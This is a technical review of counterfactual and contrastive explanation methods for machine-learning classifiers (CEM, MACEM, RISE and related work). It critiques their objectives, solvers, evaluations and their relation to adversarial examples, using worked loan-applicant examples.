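Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, criticise the Euclidean distance for ignoring where the data lie. In a simple linear example, using this distance put the counterfactuals in a region with almost no data. They propose treating the original and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same population. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls how similar the two must be.

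Suppose income and savings follow a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of 0.8. The most probable point on the boundary for A is then about (0.68, 0.63), because people with higher incomes usually have more savings. This point is more plausible than the one reached by raising income alone, but less sparse. The nearly equal changes also obscure the fact that the model gives income twice the weight of savings, because they reflect the correlation in the data as well as the model's weights.

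### Masks for images

Researchers explaining image classifiers used both random and optimised perturbations. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers random parts of an image and records the model's score for the class of interest. It makes each mask by enlarging and smoothing a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left a high score, to get a map of the important regions. This needs only query access, but it took 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some maps were noisy. RISE did better than LIME on a test that removes the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the score falls, but LIME had only 1,000 samples per image.

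Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, optimised the mask with gradients. They looked for the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply, or the smallest that preserves the score by itself. They removed a region by blurring it or replacing it with noise or a constant colour. The search took 300 gradient steps and required full access to the model. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", it picked out the spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Their first version often exploited quirks of the network. In one picture, it drew swirls around the rim of a cup instead of hiding anything. They reduced this problem by using coarse, smooth masks and shifting them randomly by a few pixels, so that a solution could not depend on fine detail.

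### Adversarial examples

The swirls illustrate the main objection to finding counterfactuals by optimisation. A change can minimise the objective and still mean nothing to people, as adversarial examples do. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared Wachter and colleagues' method with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Where a linear function approximates the model well, all three can produce the same change:

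δ = (m/‖w‖²)·w

Here m is the missing score and w is the list of the model's weights. For applicant A, m is 2 and w is (2, 1), so the change is (0.8, 0.4). DeepFool would therefore attack the loan model with the same change that a bank might report as an explanation.

The same formula gives an invisible change when the input is an image. For example, a linear model might score images of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, using a weight of 1 or −1 on each pixel. Raising its score by 2 means changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 shades of grey.

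Wachter and colleagues knew of the connection but thought their counterfactuals differed from adversarial examples in two ways. Their distance favours larger changes to a few features, while most attacks use distances that favour tiny changes to many. They also suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and so don't describe a possible world. They considered it at least as important for a counterfactual to be possible as to be close, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to ensure this for images.

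Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both arguments. Sparsity cannot be enough, because Su and colleagues found that changing a single pixel usually made a network misclassify an image, and that pixel explains nothing even though it is easy to see. Adversarial images aren't impossible either, since some still fool a network after being printed and photographed.

Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the features mean. People understand income and have views about whether it should affect a loan, but the redness of one pixel is no reason for calling something a building. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race still explains the decision, though it also shows that the decision was unjust. Browne and Swift suggest describing changes to a network's internal features instead of its pixels. For example, a network might have called an image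 a car if its hubcap detector had responded more strongly. However, many internal features have no clear meaning, such as one researchers found that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect image classifier would therefore still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that resembles a given 3, but no adversarial examples. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

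He also doubts that meaningful features distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. An applicant who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets has fooled the model using a feature everyone understands. In his view, images produce so many adversarial examples because the training data cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The nearest input with a different label probably lies in a region without training data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Tabular data have fewer features and simpler relationships between them, so a small change is more likely to produce a realistic case that the model handles properly.

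Freiesleben's definition is clear for images of digits but hard to apply to loans. Deciding whether the changed version of A is misclassified requires knowing whether an imaginary person would repay. Browne and Swift point out that when an institution uses a model to make decisions, there may be no independent truth to check those decisions against. Freiesleben admits that true labels are often unavailable and suggests looking at causes instead, so that a change is adversarial if it flips the decision by altering something causally irrelevant, such as the number of pets. However, this requires knowing the causes, and in images, pixels may not be the right level at which to describe them.

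The two accounts also imply different remedies. If the distance measure were the problem, a better one would remove adversarial examples. Freiesleben doubts this because an adversarial image looks almost identical to the original, so any measure that matches human judgement should also treat the two as close. He thinks the problem is partly that the model has not learned the concepts people use.

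Some evidence supports him. According to *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021), Tsipras and colleagues studied networks trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks. The perturbations that still fooled these networks contained recognisable features of the target class. Individual pixels meant no more to people than before, so meaningful inputs can't be the whole explanation. Browne and Swift could reply that they were asking for more meaningful internal features, and that these networks had developed them.

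Retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use, because it produces a different model. They can only change the search, by choosing another penalty or restricting the allowed changes to the input.

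## Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives, 2018

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) adapt an algorithm for attacking image classifiers by restricting how it may change an input. Their contrastive explanations method (CEM) finds the pertinent negative with a search that can only add to the input, and the pertinent positive with one that can only remove from it. Together, the two results support statements such as "this image is a 3 because these pixels are lit and those are not".

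CEM adapts the attack from *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), whose first author, Pin-Yu Chen, also worked on CEM. It keeps the attack's loss function, penalty on the size of the change, solver and number of iterations. It adds the restriction to additions or deletions and the objective for pertinent positives.

### The two objectives

Let s(x) be the model's score for the original class at an input x, and r(x) the highest score among the other classes. For a pertinent negative, CEM looks for the addition δ that minimises

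c·max(s(x0 + δ) − r(x0 + δ), −κ) + β·Σ|δk| + Σδk² + γ·‖x0 + δ − AE(x0 + δ)‖²

The term multiplied by c is a hinge-like loss that compares the original class's score with the highest score among the other classes, so the user doesn't have to choose a target class. The loss falls as the original class loses its lead, until another class is ahead by the margin κ. Changing the input further doesn't reduce the loss.

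For applicant A, we give refusal a fixed score of 0 and approval the loan score z. The loss is then max(2 − 2·δ1 − δ2, −κ). With κ = 0, it stops falling at the decision boundary. With κ = 1, it stops at z = 1, where the approval probability is 0.73. The solution under Wachter and colleagues' squared loss stopped short of the boundary because that loss's gradient shrinks as the gap closes, whereas the hinge-like loss has a constant gradient until it stops falling. With κ = 0 and β = 0.1, any c above 0.86 puts the minimum exactly on the boundary.

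The next two terms are the elastic-net penalty, β times the sum of the absolute changes plus the sum of the squared changes. The last term is γ times the squared distance between the changed input and its reconstruction by an autoencoder, AE, trained on real data. This term favours plausible results, and setting γ to 0 turns it off.

For a pertinent positive, CEM searches over the part of the input that it keeps, p. Each entry of p lies between 0 and the original value, and the objective is

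c·max(r(p) − s(p), −κ) + β·Σ|pk| + Σpk² + γ·‖p − AE(p)‖²

The two scores swap places because the original class must now keep the higher score. The penalties apply to what remains, not to what the search removed, so they favour a small remainder.

### The elastic net on the loan model

On the boundary, A's changes satisfy 2·δ1 + δ2 = 2. The elastic-net penalty is smallest there at

δ = (0.8 + β/10, 0.4 − β/5)

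With β = 0, the solution is the nearest point by straight-line distance, (0.8, 0.4). As β rises, more of the change is in income. At β = 1 the solution is (0.9, 0.2), and at β = 2 it is (1, 0), which leaves savings unchanged, as does any larger β. The elastic net thus combines the two distances that gave different answers for A earlier, and β sets their relative weight. At CEM's published setting of β = 0.1, the solution is (0.81, 0.38), which is hardly sparser than with no absolute-value term.

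The same calculation gives applicant B's pertinent positive. B is at (2, 1), and the part that CEM keeps has to reach the boundary from zero, which is where A is. B's pertinent positive at β = 0.1 is therefore also (0.81, 0.38), meaning B would still have got the loan with an income 0.81 standard deviations above average and savings 0.38 above.

Psychologists call "even if" statements like these semi-factuals. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) describes experiments by McCloy and Byrne in which counterfactuals led people to see the changed event as more of a cause of the outcome, while semi-factuals led them to see it as less of one. A pertinent positive read as a semi-factual may therefore teach B more about what didn't matter than about what did.

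### How the solver works

The sum of absolute changes has no defined gradient at zero, and ordinary gradient methods rarely leave a feature exactly unchanged. When Chen and colleagues tried one such method on handwritten digits, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average sum of absolute changes only from 22.5 to 22.3. With the solver that CEM later adopted, the same increase reduced it from 22.6 to 13.6. The straight-line length of the change rose from 1.95 to 2.40, the same trade-off as with A.

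That solver is a projected version of FISTA, the "fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm". Suppose it starts from δ = (0, 0) for applicant A, with c = 10, β = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01. The gradient of the loss is (−20, −10), so the gradient step moves δ to (0.2, 0.1). The shrinkage step then moves every entry towards zero by β, and sets entries no larger than β in magnitude to zero, which leaves (0.1, 0). The projection step returns any entry outside the permitted range to that range, for example by setting a negative entry of a pertinent negative to zero. Here both entries are already in range, so δ stays at (0.1, 0).

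The following round doesn't start exactly from the new δ. It starts a little further along in the direction of the latest move, at

δ(new) + k/(k + 3)·(δ(new) − δ(old))

where k is the number of rounds so far. This momentum speeds up the search, and CEM projects the new starting point onto the permitted range as well. After 1,000 rounds, CEM looks back over every δ that the search visited, discards those that did not get the required prediction, and keeps the one with the smallest elastic-net penalty. The last δ may not be the best, since the search can drift back across the boundary.

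The shrinkage step reduces entries much more than the objective implies. In the standard algorithm, each entry shrinks by β times the step size, which would be 0.001 here and would allow both of A's features to change. CEM's published formula instead subtracts the whole of β, as does *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*, a widely available implementation from the software company Seldon. At c = 10, A's savings can therefore never leave zero, even though the minimum of the objective changes both features. A would receive a sparser explanation than the stated β warrants, and a reader could not predict this from the objective alone.

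Dhurandhar and colleagues also search for the weight c. They try nine values, starting at 0.1, and run the solver for 1,000 iterations at each. If no δ is valid, they multiply c by 10. If one is, they lower c so that the penalties count for more. They keep the best result from all nine runs. One pertinent negative therefore takes 9,000 gradient steps, and the pertinent positive takes another 9,000. This is practical with full access to a small network. With query access and two queries per pixel at every step, a single pertinent negative for a 28 by 28 image would take about 14 million queries.

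### Digits with and without the autoencoder

Dhurandhar and colleagues first applied CEM to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with 99.4% test accuracy. Many of the pertinent negatives are easy to interpret. A short horizontal line at the top turns a 3 into a 5, another line turns a 4 into a 9, and a loop turns a 1 into a 6. LIME can't produce these explanations because it only weighs patches of the existing image. A negative weight in LIME marks something present that counts against the prediction, not something whose absence supports it.

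They ran each search without the autoencoder (γ = 0) and with it (γ = 100). The autoencoder made the added strokes thicker and more complete. When a 0 became an 8, it added pixels to the lower loop so that the two loops matched better. It also enlarged the pertinent positives. For one 2, a small part of the tail was enough to keep the prediction, but with the autoencoder the pertinent positive included a much thicker tail and more of the curve.

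Dhurandhar and colleagues preferred the second version because people can recognise it. But the smaller set of pixels already preserved the prediction, so the classifier didn't need the extra ones. They are there because a fragment of a tail doesn't look like a digit, and the autoencoder reconstructs it badly. For a pertinent positive, plausibility conflicts with minimality, since any small fragment of an image is unusual. The comparison also relies on looking at examples, without a measure of plausibility or a test with readers.

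They did not use the autoencoder in their other two experiments. One dataset was too small to train it on, and in the other they considered every permitted combination of values reasonable.

### Invoices and brain scans

The second experiment used a large company's records of millions of invoices from tens of thousands of vendors in 150 countries. An approval team had labelled each invoice as low, medium or high risk. The features recorded warning signs, such as the vendor being on a list of risky suppliers, and reassuring signs, such as the vendor having an official business number. A neural network predicted the team's labels with 91.6% accuracy.

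One high-risk invoice had three pertinent positives: unusually high spending with the vendor, a risky type of goods, and a vendor with only a PO box. Its pertinent negatives were two things the vendor lacked, registration with the company and a business number, either of which would have been reassuring. Another invoice, rated medium risk, could have moved to low or high. The smallest change that moved it was adding the vendor to a government list of forbidden parties, which raised the rating to high.

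Domain experts then judged explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each risk level. The comparison included LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers to assign each input feature a share of it. Neither method finds pertinent positives, so the comparison used the features with positive weights instead.

| Method | Pertinent positives accepted | Pertinent negatives accepted |
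|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | none produced |
| LIME | 86.6% | none produced |

One invoice in 45 is 2.2%, so CEM's lead over LRP is about one invoice and its lead over LIME is fewer than two. Chance could easily produce gaps of this size with so few cases. Dhurandhar and colleagues also don't state how many experts took part or whether they knew which method had produced each explanation. The result for pertinent negatives is more useful, even with nothing to compare it to, because it suggests that experts find statements about missing features sensible.

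Expert approval is also a poor test of fidelity. The experts judged whether the listed features were good reasons for the risk level. If the network had relied on something absurd, a faithful explanation would have listed it, and the experts would have rejected that explanation.

This matters more in the third experiment, on brain scans of 147 autistic and 146 non-autistic people. Each scan gave a table of correlations between the activity of 200 brain regions, and a single-layer network used the table to predict whether the person was autistic. The network was right only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

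Dhurandhar and colleagues explained the predictions for ten people, five from each predicted class. For four of the five people classed as autistic, the pertinent positives mostly involved the brain's visual network. For all five, the pertinent negatives mostly involved the default mode network, a set of regions that is active at rest. The pattern was reversed for the five people classed as non-autistic. LRP picked out the visual network in only two of the five people classed as autistic. Because earlier studies had reported unusual connections in both networks, Dhurandhar and colleagues concluded that CEM was better than LRP at finding the relevant features.

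The difference reflects results for just two people, and the explanations were compared with research on autism, not with the classifier's behaviour. The classifier is wrong about nearly four people in ten, so it may not have learned what earlier studies found, and a faithful explanation of it need not agree with those studies. The researchers also suggested that CEM could help reduce diagnostic errors, but the experiment did not test this.

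Finally, they fed the results back into the classifiers. On all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept its class and every pertinent negative changed it. This 100% validity follows from the selection rule, because CEM discards every candidate without the required prediction before it chooses one. The figure shows that the search always found at least one valid candidate, but it can't establish the harder part of the claim, that the chosen candidate was minimal.

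### Are pertinent negatives just counterfactuals?

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, argue that computing a pertinent negative is the same problem as computing a counterfactual. They define a pertinent negative as the change δ that gives x0 + δ a chosen different class with the smallest sum of absolute changes. This is a counterfactual under the Manhattan distance, so existing methods can find it, including exact solvers for linear models. CEM can't guarantee the best solution, and its results may depend heavily on the chosen β, γ and c.

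Their definition drops the rule that a pertinent negative may only add to the input. This makes no difference for applicant A, because the nearest change that flips the decision consists only of increases. But it matters for applicant B, who has no pertinent negative in CEM's sense. Every counterfactual for B involves a decrease, and adding income or savings only raises B's score. Dhurandhar and colleagues thought one could almost always find pertinent negatives. This is more likely for images, where extra strokes can turn one digit into another, than for a model in which every feature counts in the applicant's favour.

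The rule also gives a pertinent negative its meaning. An explanation can say "because this line is absent" only if the change added that line. A change that erases part of a digit shows that something already present mattered. Artelt and Hammer's version is easier to compute and more often has a solution, but it no longer separates reasons based on absence from reasons based on presence.

Dhurandhar and colleagues expected reasons based on missing features to be most useful when the classes are similar, like flu and pneumonia. An explanation of why a picture shows a microwave and not an aeroplane could list so many missing features that it would overwhelm the reader.

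### Empty and shrunken pertinent positives

Artelt and Hammer also found two problems with pertinent positives. One is that the pertinent positive is empty if the model gives an input of all zeros the same class as the original, because no features are needed to get that class. This happens with applicant A, since the model refuses the average applicant. In such cases, they suggest giving only the pertinent negative or forcing the search to keep some features.

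The other problem is that the features that remain tend to shrink. B's pertinent positive of (0.81, 0.38) keeps less than half of each feature, so it is unclear which of them B needed for approval. Artelt and Hammer therefore first minimise the sum of absolute values, which for B gives (1, 0) and removes savings. They then move the remaining features as close to their original values as possible without changing the prediction, which gives (2, 0). B can now see that this income would have been enough with average savings.

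If the kept features must retain their exact values, an even simpler method for a linear model is to sort the features by their contribution to the score and keep them from the largest down until the prediction holds. B's income contributes 4 and B's savings contribute 1. The prediction requires 2, so income alone is enough.

They tested the two-step method on four small datasets, leaving out every case where the all-zero input had the same class. For logistic regression, it always reduced the pertinent positive to a single feature, even on breast-cancer data with 30 features, and matched the sparsity of the exact method. On three of the datasets, the second step also returned that feature almost to its original value. On digit images, however, the sparsest pertinent positives had few pixels or none and looked nothing like digits. Adding a constraint that kept the result in a dense region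 of the data fixed this but made the pertinent positives less sparse, much as the autoencoder had for CEM.

Even a clear pertinent positive is sufficient only relative to the base values. B's income of 2 is enough to get the loan when savings are average, but with savings three standard deviations below average, the score would be −1 and the model would reject the application.

### Gradients, zeros and categories

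CEM needs the model's gradients, so it can't be used on random forests or on networks available only through a query interface. Seldon's *CEM*, the documentation for its implementation, describes an option to estimate gradients from the model's outputs, but warns that this takes a lot of computation for large models with many features. The implementation can recompute the estimates less often to reduce the number of queries.

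The 2018 method also treats zero as the absence of a feature. This suits digits on a black background and the invoice data, where a warning sign is either present or not, but it makes little sense for a person's age or blood pressure. Standardising the data moves zero to the average, but then about half the values are negative. Raising someone's savings from −1 to −0.5 then counts as an addition, even though it brings them closer to "absent". Seldon lets users set a separate base value for each feature, with the median or mean as a fallback, and stresses that choosing these values well requires knowledge of the subject.

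CEM handles categorical features poorly because it treats every feature as a real number. It can settle on meaningless values between categories, as Wachter and colleagues' search did for race. If a table codes occupations from 1 to 5, CEM also counts a change from 1 to 5 as larger than a change from 1 to 2. In 2019, Dhurandhar and colleagues themselves cited CEM's need for gradients, its fixed zero and its neglect of categories as their reasons for developing MACEM, a version for tables that only needs to query the model.

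## Contrastive explanations from queries alone, 2019

MACEM, the model-agnostic contrastive explanations method, keeps CEM's search but needs only the model's class probabilities. LIME could already explain a model through queries alone, but the industry experts whom Dhurandhar and colleagues consulted were moving away from surrogates such as LIME, which did not meet their regulatory standards.

### Distance from a base value

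CEM treated zero as absence. MACEM gives every feature k its own base value bk and measures presence as distance from that value. As before, s is the model's score for the original class and r is the highest score among the others. The pertinent negative is the δ that minimises

c·max(s(x0 + δ) − r(x0 + δ), −κ) + β·Σ|δk| + Σδk² − γ·p(x0 + δ)

and leaves every feature at least as far from its base value as it was in x0. The pertinent positive minimises

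c·max(r(x0 + δ) − s(x0 + δ), −κ) + β·Σ|x0k + δk − bk| + Σ(x0k + δk − bk)² − γ·p(x0 + δ)

and leaves every feature no further from its base value than it was. The elastic-net penalty therefore applies to the change in the first case and to what remains above or below the base in the second. If all features are positive and every base value is zero, the two rules are the same as CEM's.

The last term, which replaces CEM's autoencoder, favours inputs that are probable under p, an estimate of the data distribution. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to 0 in all their experiments, so nothing in those searches favoured plausible results.

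The paper illustrates the method with a rejected applicant from the German Credit data. The pertinent positive shows that the model would still have rejected this person if they had not needed a co-applicant and had owed less on their credit card. The pertinent negative shows that more money in the current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants would have led to approval. A lower rate can count as an "addition" if it is further from the base value.

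Ideally, the user supplies the base values. Otherwise, MACEM uses the median for numerical features and the most common value for categorical ones. A few extreme values hardly affect the median, and if a feature is usually zero, its median is zero but its mean is not. The argument for using the most common category is that rare values are more informative. For example, most people in a set of health records don't have cancer, so a record of cancer stands out.

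Empty pertinent positives were already a problem under CEM, and these defaults make them more likely. An input made entirely of base values is a typical case, so the model will often put it in the largest class. With κ = 0, the best pertinent positive for every other input in that class is then the same empty one. Dhurandhar and colleagues noticed that many inputs in a class shared a pertinent positive, and took this as a sign that pertinent positives capture the more general features of a class.

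### Applicant B and the rule against moving towards the base

Applicant B had no pertinent negative under CEM but has a strange one under MACEM. With base values of (0, 0), B's income, currently 2, must be at least 2 or at most −2, and B's savings, currently 1, must be at least 1 or at most −1. The nearest point on the decision boundary that meets these constraints is (2, −2), which is 3 units away. The nearest counterfactual, (0.8, 0.4), is only 1.34 units away, but MACEM can't use it because both features have moved towards the base.

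B would therefore learn that the loan depended on not having savings two standard deviations below average. This is true but highlights the wrong feature, because B's approval depends mainly on income, and a smaller fall in income alone would have reached the boundary. The explanation can't include that fall, because it would move B's income closer to average.

The search may not even find (2, −2). It starts at B and takes small steps. If a step lowers B's savings from 1 to 0.9, the projection puts them back to 1, so the search can only get to the other side if a single step lowers savings by more than 1.

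The same rule can affect refused applicants. MACEM treats a rise in savings from −1 to −0.5 as a removal, whereas CEM treated it as an addition. So someone with below-average savings can't learn that slightly higher savings would have secured the loan. In a pertinent negative, their savings may only stay the same, fall further, or rise to at least 1. Artelt and Hammer's definition, which drops the rule, would allow the small increase.

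Applicant A is already at the base values, so the rule excludes nothing for A. A's pertinent negative is still (0.81, 0.38) at β = 0.1, if the search reaches the minimum.

### Estimating a slope from random directions

To replace the gradient, MACEM moves a short distance μ from the current point in each of q random directions and records how the objective changes. The standard form of the estimate appears in Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2018), in *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization*, which Dhurandhar and colleagues cite:

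estimated gradient of f at x = (d/(q·μ))·Σ [f(x + μ·uj) − f(x)]·uj

Here d is the number of features and each uj is a random direction of length 1. (The formula printed in the MACEM paper divides by μ twice, which would make the estimate far too large whenever μ is small.)

Each term measures the slope in one direction and produces a vector along that direction. For example, the loan score z has gradient (2, 1). The slope along the income axis is 2, and multiplying by d = 2 gives (4, 0). The savings axis gives (0, 2). The average of the two is (2, 1), which matches the gradient exactly. But the estimate from a single random direction can be badly wrong. The direction (0.6, 0.8) also has a slope of 2 and gives (2.4, 3.2), which makes savings appear to matter more than income.

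Unlike LIME, MACEM uses random perturbations only to choose the direction of its next step. After each step, it draws new perturbations around the new point. It returns a changed input that the model itself has classified.

Dhurandhar and colleagues used 50 directions and 100 steps. Each step takes 51 queries, one at the current point and one for each direction, so a search takes about 5,100 queries, close to LIME's usual 5,000. A full contrastive explanation takes two searches, or about 10,200 queries. If MACEM had kept CEM's 9,000 steps, the pertinent negative alone would have taken 459,000 queries.

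The expected squared error of the estimate is at most

O((q + d)/q)·‖∇f‖² + O(μ²·L²·d²)

where ∇f is the true gradient and L limits how quickly that gradient can change from point to point. The O means that the bound leaves out constant factors. The first term is the error from trying only some of the possible directions. The second arises because the function may curve over the distance μ. A smaller μ reduces the second term but, as Liu and colleagues warn, noise in a real system can swamp the difference between two nearly identical inputs.

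For a linear function with d features, an estimate from q directions has an expected squared error of exactly (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient. With 50 directions and the 20 features of the German Credit data, the typical error is about 62% of the gradient's length. Another dataset, on the smell of molecules, has 4,869 features. With 50 directions, the typical error there would be nearly ten times the gradient's length, and the estimate would point about 84 degrees away from the true gradient. A search using such estimates still moves in the right direction on average, but most of each step is noise.

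Random directions are also a questionable choice for tabular data with few features. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, point out that once the number of directions reaches the number of features, changing one feature at a time is more accurate. For the German Credit data, changing one feature at a time would take 21 queries per step instead of 51. Four of the five datasets in the MACEM tests have 24 features or fewer, so at least for a smooth model, the simpler estimate would have been more accurate with fewer queries.

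### Slopes for decision trees

The error bound assumes that the model is smooth. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested MACEM on decision trees up to five levels deep and on forests of 100 trees, whose outputs are step functions. A five-level tree has at most 32 possible outputs, and its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. No finite L exists for such a model, so the bound does not apply.

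The estimate can still be useful because, averaged over random directions, it equals the gradient of a smoothed function that changes gradually where f jumps. The smoothed function's value at x is the average of f over all points within a distance μ of x.

Suppose that a tree refuses everyone with an income below 1 and approves everyone else, with scores of 0 and 1. For a single feature, the smoothed slope is

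[f(x + μ) − f(x − μ)]/(2μ)

Applicant A has an income of 0. If μ is 0.5, the two test points are −0.5 and 0.5. Both score 0, so the slope is 0 and the search leaves income unchanged. If μ is 1.5, the points are −1.5 and 1.5, which score 0 and 1. The slope is 1/3, and the search correctly raises income.

A large μ therefore helps the search find a distant threshold, but it makes the threshold's exact position harder to find. With μ = 1.5, the ramp has a constant slope from an income of −0.5 to 2.5, so the slope gives no indication that the decision changes at 1. This can lead to a larger change than necessary, but not to an invalid explanation, because MACEM selects its final δ as CEM does.

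A forest is easier to search than a single tree because averaging 100 trees replaces a few large jumps in the output with many small ones. Having many features makes the search harder. With 4,869 features, a random step of length μ changes each one by only about μ/70, and a five-level tree splits on at most 31 of them, so most test points will give exactly the same output as the current point unless μ is large or a threshold is very close. MACEM did find valid explanations for these trees, so some of its test points must have crossed thresholds.

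### Two ways to handle categories

A search that adds small amounts to features needs some way to represent a change of occupation or housing type. MACEM's simpler method, the frequency map, places the values of a categorical feature on a line according to how common they are. A value that occurs n times in the data gets the position

(nmax − n)/(nmax − 1)

where nmax is the count of the most common value. If A, B and C occur 11, 6 and 1 times, their positions are 0, 0.5 and 1. The search moves freely between 0 and 1, and MACEM rounds to the nearest position before each query, so the model only ever receives real categories. Dividing by nmax − 1 keeps values that are almost equally common close together. With counts of 11 and 10, the positions are 0 and 0.1. Stretching the scale to the least common value would have put them at opposite ends.

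The map adds no columns, but its order doesn't depend on the model. A search that starts at A has to pass through B to reach C, even if B makes the desired prediction less likely. Two equally common values share a position, so the map doesn't distinguish them. The rounding also adds jumps, even when the model is smooth.

Combined with the rule about base values, the map lets a pertinent negative replace a category only with an equally common or rarer one, which rules out some of the most natural explanations. Suppose a model refuses an applicant a loan because they are unemployed, and most applicants in the data have jobs. Employment is the base value, and a pertinent negative may not move towards it, so MACEM can't report that the applicant would have got the loan if they had been employed. Van Looveren and Klaise later placed categories by distances computed from the data instead of by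 frequency.

The second method, simplex sampling, gives each category a probability instead of putting the categories in order. If the probabilities for three occupations are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, MACEM draws occupations in those proportions, queries the model with each, and averages the outputs. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the search can gradually shift them towards the occupations that help.

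Dhurandhar and colleagues consider simplex sampling theoretically sounder but used the frequency map in their experiments because it takes less computation. If every evaluation in simplex sampling averaged ten draws, a search would take 51,000 queries instead of 5,100. Simplex sampling also needs a separate column for every category and has to adjust the weights after each step to keep them valid probabilities.

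### The comparison with LIME

The tests used five public datasets.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| FICO home-equity credit | 10,459 | 24 | 2 |
| Sky Survey (astronomy) | 10,000 | 17 | 3 |
| Vertebral Column (spinal conditions) | 310 | 6 | 3 |
| Olfaction (pleasant or unpleasant smells) | 476 | 4,869 | 2 |

Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a decision tree and a random forest on 75% of each dataset, explained their predictions on the remaining 25%, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

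LIME produces weights, not changed inputs, so they had to construct the changed inputs from the weights. For a pertinent positive, they set every feature with a negative weight to its base value and kept the others. For a pertinent negative, they set every feature with a positive weight to its base value. The next table shows the results for pertinent negatives of the forests, with MACEM's figure before LIME's.

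| Dataset | Class changed | Feature ranking (correlation) | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 100% / 9% | 0.48 / 0.46 | 30% / 14% |
| FICO | 100% / 41% | 0.54 / 0.31 | 55% / 33% |
| Sky Survey | 100% / 40% | 0.54 / 0.36 | 90% / 88% |
| Vertebral Column | 100% / 19% | 0.33 / 0.23 | 100% / 89% |
| Olfaction | 100% / 19% | 0.82 / 0.65 | 75% / 52% |

For the trees, LIME's stand-ins for pertinent negatives changed the class in 10% to 49% of cases. All of MACEM's pertinent positives kept the original class, while LIME's stand-ins for them kept it in 33% to 96% of cases.

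We can learn little from the first column because the comparison is unfair to LIME. MACEM reaches 100% because, like CEM, it discards every candidate without the required class. LIME's stand-ins are built without checking the class. They also move features towards the base values, which MACEM's definition of a pertinent negative forbids. Applicant A, for example, is already at the base values, so the stand-in for A's pertinent negative is A again, and it fails whatever weights LIME has found.

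Dhurandhar and colleagues did not compare their method with Growing Spheres, which would have been a better baseline because it also searches for counterfactuals through queries alone. None of their three measures records how large the changes were. The tests therefore can't show whether 5,100 guided queries find smaller changes than the same number of random ones.

The ranking measure is more informative. It resets important features one at a time, records the effect on the probability of the original class, and compares the resulting ranking with the ranking given by the explanation. MACEM did better than LIME in 19 of the 20 comparisons across both kinds of model and explanation, but several of the differences were small, and MACEM's correlation for pertinent positives of the Vertebral Column forest was only 0.20.

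MACEM ranks features by how far they have moved, or by how far they remain from the base, in standard deviations. A feature can therefore rank highly because it had to change a lot, as savings did for applicant B, rather than because the model is sensitive to it.

The overlap measure counts how many of an explanation's top features also belong to an ideal explanation. Nobody knows the ideal, so Dhurandhar and colleagues took the training examples that met the criteria and used the one closest to the base values. But if MACEM's own result was closer to the base values, they used that as the ideal instead, which favours MACEM over LIME in those cases. Closeness to the base values is also an odd way to choose the ideal for a pertinent negative, which is supposed to be close to the original input.

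MACEM also did better than LIME in 19 of 20 comparisons on this measure, though its scores were generally lower for pertinent negatives than for pertinent positives. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that the early steps in a search rarely change the class, which leaves fewer valid pertinent negatives to choose from. If so, the smallest one found may be far from the best.

They also compared the explanations with the trees themselves, which is a more direct check of fidelity. For more than 80% of inputs in the German Credit and olfaction data, the top features of the pertinent positive matched splits near the top of the tree, and those of the pertinent negative matched splits near the bottom. This makes sense because changing the outcome of one of the last splits is often the smallest change that leads to a different class.

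### Two experts and fifty explanations

A finance expert and a neuroscientist who studies smell each judged whether 50 randomly chosen explanations were reasonable, without knowing which method had produced them. They had first looked at the decision trees and found their features sensible, so a faithful explanation of a tree was less likely to seem absurd to them. The table shows how many of the 50 each expert accepted.

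| Expert and model | Pertinent positives, MACEM / LIME | Pertinent negatives, MACEM / LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, tree | 41 / 34 | 39 / 15 |
| Finance, forest | 44 / 27 | 38 / 19 |
| Smell, tree | 43 / 34 | 40 / 18 |
| Smell, forest | 41 / 32 | 39 / 20 |

The gaps for pertinent negatives are too large to be due to chance, although there was only one expert in each field. For pertinent positives of the trees, the gap between 41 and 34 is small enough that chance could explain it.

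As with CEM, the experts' approval did not reliably indicate fidelity. On the German Credit data, only about 10% of LIME's stand-ins changed the tree's prediction, so a sample of 50 would contain about five that did. The finance expert accepted 15, of which around ten probably did not change the prediction. The same expert rejected 11 of MACEM's pertinent negatives for the tree, all of which changed its prediction.

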